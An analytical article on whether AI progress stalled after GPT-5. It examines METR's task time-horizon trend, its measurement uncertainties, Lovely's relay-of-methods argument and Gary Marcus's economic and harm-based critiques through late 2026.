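OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of expectation, and many people found it disappointing. New Scientist wrote that its "modest gains" suggested that AI progress was slowing down. In a New Yorker article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that companies had turned from building bigger models to refining existing ones. The Financial Times used Marcus's phrase when it asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?"

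This time the coverage conflated several different things. On a standard set of real software faults, GPT-5 fixed about 75% and o3, released four months earlier, about 69%, which is a modest gain over a short period. Users complained about GPT-5's manner and about losing older models. The system that set the amount of reasoning for each question had also failed on the first day, which made GPT-5 look less capable than it was. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, reported that Altman admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release, and that he had told journalists AI might be in a bubble. Lichtenberg also cited an MIT survey in which 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. The survey was finished before GPT-5 came out, so it can't be evidence about GPT-5, and a trial can fail because the company used a good tool badly.

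Lichtenberg wrote that the backlash was validating Marcus, and Marcus agreed. He called GPT-5 an "immense disappointment" and wrote that nobody believed Altman's talk of imminent AGI any more. He also shared, with some pleasure, a second "Gary Marcus apology form" that somebody had written for his former critics.

GPT-5 was a poor test of the essay's claim about size, though, because OpenAI had used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5, according to a later estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Because of its name, people had expected an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had come mostly from a much larger training run.

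### METR's measurements of task length

Since March 2025, much of the argument about whether AI is slowing down has been about one chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

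METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records their times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve amounts to this:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

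tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply that k is about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This extrapolates a long way, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% properly. But it explains how one person can be impressed by a model that does two-hour jobs while another finds it unreliable. METR also found that the failures were concentrated. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

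| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

METR has changed its set of tasks more than once, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but they show no plateau in the summer of 2025. The increase in time horizon from o3 to GPT-5, in under four months, corresponds to doubling about every 200 days, close to the long-run rate of 210 days that Greenblatt gives. GPT-5 kept up with that trend but fell short of some people's hopes. Greenblatt had thought that an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility.

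The trend then steepened. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by METR's update of 20 November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too low.

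### How far to trust the chart

The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would take. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR added longer tasks for the November update, but most of the human times are still estimates. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes AI's abilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

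Errors in the human times matter less for the estimated speed of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human finished. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under one assumption, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The rerun did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

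Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from about 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the chart's scale shows both as tenfold gains. GPT-4 started inside that easier range, and models were still crossing it in 2024, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in the period when users felt that chatbots weren't improving and understates progress since then.

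METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check, like the problems that companies use for reinforcement learning. The November update included some tasks without such answers. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at this kind of work, though. METR rated the evaluations designed by Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 4.5, as "borderline above the bar", and those from models a year earlier as "clearly below" it.

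*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work their own employees gave to AI. At 80% success, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, or one thirty-third and one forty-first of what would be expected from extrapolating METR's chart. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes on METR's tasks more than a year earlier. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than would be expected from the extrapolations.

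The 80% standard may account for some of this gap. Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, which nobody would put in a benchmark. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Impossible requests could explain a low level better than slow growth, unless people made harder requests as the models improved, which they may well have done.

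### Lovely's relay of methods

Lovely offers an explanation for why reports of a wall keep coming back while overall progress stays fast. Any single method improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as researchers use up its potential. But researchers are always working on several methods, and when one levels off, another is usually improving quickly, so overall progress can continue smoothly. A reporter who asks the people working on a method that is leveling off will be told, accurately, that its progress is slowing.

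Lovely's main example is Moore's law, which Marcus had used in Nautilus for the opposite purpose. Engineers spent decades predicting its end. Lovely grants that many of them were right about the limit they had in mind, such as how fine a pattern a given wavelength of light could print, but the industry moved to another wavelength. Marcus had stressed that the law eventually slowed anyway, and Lovely agrees, noting that chips now take about three years to improve as much as they once did in two. Anyone who expected chips to stop improving at the first obstacle would have been wrong for half a century, though it was also a mistake to expect the original pace to last forever.

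The argument depends on how often new methods arrive, which Lovely doesn't predict. If each method eventually multiplies the length of the tasks models can do by ten, and a new one arrives every year, progress is tenfold a year. If the next takes two years, the rate falls to about 3.2 times a year, and if nobody finds one, progress stops. Past success is some reason to expect more, especially with so many researchers and so much money involved, but it doesn't guarantee it. Lovely accepts this, but argues that nobody knows when progress will stop and that it is increasingly dangerous to plan as if it already had.

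He overstates his case in saying that "basically any measure" shows a steady, steep curve. He wrote the article about a year before publishing it and relied on a METR study from July 2025. That study found similar trends in several fields, but the later data on office work and judgement are less favourable to his claim.

Marcus can reply that all this was his point. After GPT-5, he wrote that "until some new technique is invented, deep learning has hit a wall" on reasoning, hallucinations, stupid errors and factuality. He and Lovely hardly disagree about the need for new techniques. Lovely concedes that enlarging GPT-3 would not have been enough, and reasoning models are a good example of the techniques Marcus said the field would need.

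But this reply makes the title much less interesting, because any unsolved problem would then count as a wall. The claim would be informative if Marcus expected the new technique to take a long time, or to come from outside deep learning. But o1 came out before the late-2024 reports of a plateau, and OpenAI made it by training a neural network in a different way. Reasoning was first on Marcus's list, and within about a year of his writing the list, models of this kind were proving open mathematical conjectures. They still make factual errors, but fewer.

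### Marcus's case in late 2026

Most of Marcus's current criticism of the industry would hold even if deep learning were not hitting a wall. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) starts from an August 2023 article in which he asked whether generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He had argued that because all the companies used similar methods and data, none could keep a lead, and they would end up in a price war. Three years later, he writes, prices are lower, competition is stronger and "profits remain elusive". Developing the Claude 5.5 family of models reportedly cost Anthropic $10 billion. He accepts that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it will improve "fast enough to justify the trillions being invested".

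This claim is about how much models improve for the money spent, and it is easier to defend than the claim that improvement has stopped. It also fits what OpenAI and Google found about their own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) further supports it. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that led its general ranking. These results come from one employer with demanding work, and a model that falls short of that standard can still be well worth paying for.

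The financial evidence is mixed. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but reported an operating loss of $567 million in its securities filing. It had made an operating profit the quarter before, though Marcus dismisses that profit as the result of subsidies from Musk and a brief craze for using as many tokens as possible. Nobody can yet say whether the industry will earn back what it has spent.

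Marcus relied more heavily on share prices. Over six months Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%, which he thought looked like a bubble popping. But by his own account the immediate causes were upheaval in Nvidia's leadership and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, neither of which has much to do with how well the models work. He also thought Anthropic's initial public offering might be in jeopardy, but a week later Newsroom America summarised an article that called the offering a blockbuster.

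Marcus concedes one mistake, saying that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he had expected. He compares generative AI to the cartoon character Wile E. Coyote, as Hinton had done with radiologists, and says he could never tell when investors would look down. The comparison lets him predict a fall without giving a date.

In other articles from that autumn, Marcus based his case on harm. On 9 September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott because, he said, the leading companies were doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without the public's consent. In October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a recent wave of computer break-ins. This list is in some tension with his complaint that the systems don't work well, since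 large-scale hacking is a worry mainly because models have become much more capable at it. Unreliable systems can still do damage, for example by producing large amounts of poor disinformation. Marcus says that he isn't very worried about human extinction.

Critics of AI now disagree about whether it has hit a wall. Lovely published his article after reading a post by someone who was tempted to argue that "anti-AI people keep falling for" the industry's line that the technology will keep getting better. Lovely is a critic of the race to build more powerful AI, and he thinks dismissing further progress would leave people unprepared for it. Most of those who denied the wall in 2022 were enthusiasts, but some who deny it in 2026 are afraid of the technology.

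In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that either side can make its claim precise. Saying that AI is "hitting the wall", or that it is improving exponentially, requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat. He argues that no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark score has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the models are improving, while METR's hours can double indefinitely. On METR's chart, the rise from five minutes to two hours looks about as large as the rise from two hours to a working week, but the chart doesn't show which was the bigger advance.
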